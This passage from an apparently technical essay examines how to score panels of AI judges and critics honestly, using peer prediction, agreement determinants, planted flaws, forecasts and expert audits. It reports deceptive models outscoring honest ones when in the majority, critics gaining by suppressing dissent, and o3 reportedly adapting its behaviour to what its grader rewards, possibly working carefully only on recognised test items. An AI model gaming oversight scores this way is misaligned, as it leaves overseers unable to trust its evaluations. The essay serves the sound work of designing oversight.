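Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be right, and each member is right 80% of the time with independent errors. Two honest members then agree on 68% of questions. If one says yes, an expert that knows this rate raises its estimate of the probability that the other will say yes from 50% to 68%. With natural logarithms, a member earns log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 when the other agrees and loses 0.45 when it doesn't.

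| What the member does while the others are honest | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reports its own answer | 0.07 |
| Answers at random | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite of its own answer | −0.21 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the members and the expert have the same expectations about everyone's answers, and that no other equilibrium gives any member a higher reward. If expectations differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium in a large, varied pool.

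In one training experiment, researchers first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. They then generated several answers to each question, scored them by peer prediction, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

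The scores are less reliable as a general measure of correctness. At the level of whole subjects, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Strong experts did worse than weak ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can predict most answers without help, which leaves little for an honest answer to add.

#### When the members share a mistake

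These guarantees concern honesty, meaning that a member reports its own answer. That answer can still be wrong, and a mistake that members share also helps predict what they will report.

Members of the earlier jury are right on 80% of questions overall but on only 10% of the misleading ones. Two of them agree on 82% of questions, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. This raises their average score from 0.07 to 0.22, although they are no more accurate. On a misleading question, a member that repeats the common mistake earns 0.34 on average, while one that gives the right answer loses 0.87. Under a minority reward, the right answer would usually be the only one to earn anything.

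A member might avoid this penalty by explaining the right answer and why others will probably get it wrong, since the expert can then use the explanation to predict the others' mistakes. Qiu and colleagues' method allows this in principle because it scores whole written answers, but a panel that reports only votes does not.

In their own tests with four members and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored below honest ones when one member was deceptive, but above them when two or three were. Scoring with a much weaker expert was more resistant to deceptive majorities. The deceptive members had been instructed to lie, so these tests did not cover honest mistakes shared by every member, which an overseer might find harder to detect.

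#### Scoring the pattern of agreement

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores judges with a formula that needs no expert. Several judges label each answer in a batch as right or wrong, and the system splits the batch into two halves. For each pair of judges, it counts how often in each half both said right ($a$), both said wrong ($d$), or they disagreed in each direction ($b$ and $c$). It then calculates the determinant $ad - bc$ for each half and multiplies the two results. A judge's score is the sum of these products over all the other judges.

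A judge that approves everything without checking scores zero, because two of the four counts are then zero. But a judge that reverses all its labels scores the same as an honest one, since both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, a 2016 paper, shows that in a large class of such schemes, telling the truth can never score strictly higher than agreeing to swap labels.

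The three 7-billion-parameter judges in the experiment adjusted their labels in response to these scores, without any model training. On difficult school science questions, their majority vote was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. Most of the improvement came from the two weaker judges, which rose from 57% and 60% to about 86%, while the strongest rose only from 83% to 85%. The vote was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge by the end, so the gain came from improving the individual judges rather than from combining different ones.

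The theory assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that the judges run separately, but separate judges can share mistakes, as most measurements of model errors confirm. Two judges that make exactly the same mistakes can produce the same counts as two judges that are always right.

In the earlier example with three critics, A and B object to flawed answers 1 to 8, C objects to answers 5 to 10, and nobody objects to the ten sound answers. Suppose both halves of the batch follow this pattern.

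| Critic | Leave-one-out contribution, any objection rejects | Determinant score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10,240 |
| B | 0 | 10,240 |
| C | 2 | 2,048 |
| C, if it stops reporting flaws 9 and 10 | 0 | 4,608 |

A and B earn the most because each predicts the other perfectly. C would more than double its score by not reporting the two flaws that only it catches. Peer prediction can therefore reward redundancy and discourage useful dissent, which is the opposite of the risk with a difference bonus.

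C's silence doesn't contradict the proof that honesty is rewarded, because the proof assumes that a judge knows only its own verdict on each item. C also knows which flaws its colleagues miss, and gains from that knowledge. The assumption matters beyond this example. Frongillo and Kash (2025) show in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* that most equilibria of several well-known yes-or-no schemes disappear when members observe more than they can report.

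Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe a related problem among students who grade one another's essays. Students could base their grades on length or formatting, which takes no effort and makes agreement easy. A scheme that uses only the grades cannot distinguish judgments of quality from judgments of length. They prove that for any scheme that doesn't rely on knowledge of how grades are distributed, there are situations in which every student does better by using the easy feature. Models could likewise judge answers by their length, confident tone or formatting.

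### Rewarding members on items with known answers

Gao and colleagues recommend that the overseer check a random sample of items, reward members for agreeing with a trusted evaluation on those items, and give a fixed reward for the rest. If careful work takes effort equivalent to $c$ points and earns a member $g$ more points than careless work on a checked item, the overseer has to check at least a fraction $c/g$ of the items. For example, if $c = 0.05$ and $g = 0.5$, checking one item in ten is enough. Under conditions that all the schemes they examined meet, adding peer prediction on the unchecked items would never reduce the number of checks needed and could increase it, because it would reward members for following one another's shortcuts and the checks would have to outweigh that reward.

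A fixed reward on unchecked items doesn't affect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, so the overseer can leave those items out. The whole training signal must then come from items with known answers. These can come from flaws the overseer plants, questions whose answers will become known later, or expert audits.

#### Do scores on planted flaws carry over?

Planted flaws are easy to create, and the overseer knows where they are, but natural flaws are often harder to find. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark of research papers, the best model found 71.6% of planted errors. Dong cites two studies of natural flaws. In the first, from 2025, no model found more than 21.1% of real errors serious enough for published corrections. In the second, from 2026, the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. These studies used different models and papers, so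 they don't show how far any one critic's score would fall from planted to natural flaws. But they suggest that an overseer shouldn't assume a critic will find natural flaws at the same rate as planted ones.

When an overseer plants errors to score contributions, the mix of errors matters as much as their difficulty. Dong tested a program that traces reported numbers to their sources alongside a model that audits the same reports. In 49 reports, the planted error made the report inconsistent with its own records. In another 25, the same wrong number appeared everywhere. The program caught all 49 inconsistencies but none of the consistent errors, while the model flagged 23 of those 25. An overseer would therefore measure the model's contribution as zero if they planted only inconsistencies, and the program's as zero if they planted only consistent errors.

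A similar test on data files gave a less extreme result. A program written from the files' documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty files, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The program's leave-one-out contribution was therefore 47 and the model's was 20. The model missed all 20 files with duplicated rows and all 20 in which the values to be predicted were shuffled, so more faults of those kinds would have lowered its share.

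Training adds another risk, because a critic rewarded for finding planted flaws may learn to recognise the habits of whoever plants them. The late version of o3 behaved very differently depending on what it inferred the grader would reward. If a model like that could recognise planted flaws, it might work carefully only on those. Planted flaws are safer if they are hard to tell from natural ones, for example because they are taken from mistakes that models have made.

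#### Waiting for the answer

Forecasts avoid the problem of artificial items, since events eventually settle them. The overseer can store each member's forecast and calculate contributions once the outcomes are known. But each outcome provides little information. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one member forecasts 70% while another forecasts 60%. The better forecast's squared error is only 0.01 lower on average. On a single question, it is 0.07 lower if the event happens and 0.13 higher if it doesn't. The overseer would need about 340 such questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

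By the time a question resolves, the overseer may have updated the model several times, so the reward would apply to behaviour the model no longer has. Performance on questions that resolve within weeks may also be a poor guide to performance on questions that take years. Some work, such as judging whether a research plan is sound, may never produce a clear outcome.

#### How few items show a contribution

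Experts can audit the panel's real work, but this is expensive, and most audited items provide no information about any one member's contribution. Suppose a member changes the panel's result on 4% of yes-or-no items, from wrong to right on 2.5% and from right to wrong on 1.5%. Its contribution is then 1 percentage point. Experts would have to audit about 1,600 random items for that contribution to reach twice its standard error, and the member would change the result on only about 64 of them.

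When a panel votes, the overseer can find those 64 items without knowing any answers, by recounting the stored votes without the member and seeing where the result changes. Experts then need to audit only those items, which cuts their work by 96% and gives nearly the same estimate. A debate would have to be rerun without the member, and chance differences between runs would make some items look pivotal when they aren't.

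If an overseer audits only pivotal items, no expert will check a flawed answer that every member accepts. The overseer therefore also needs to audit a random sample of the items on which the panel agrees.
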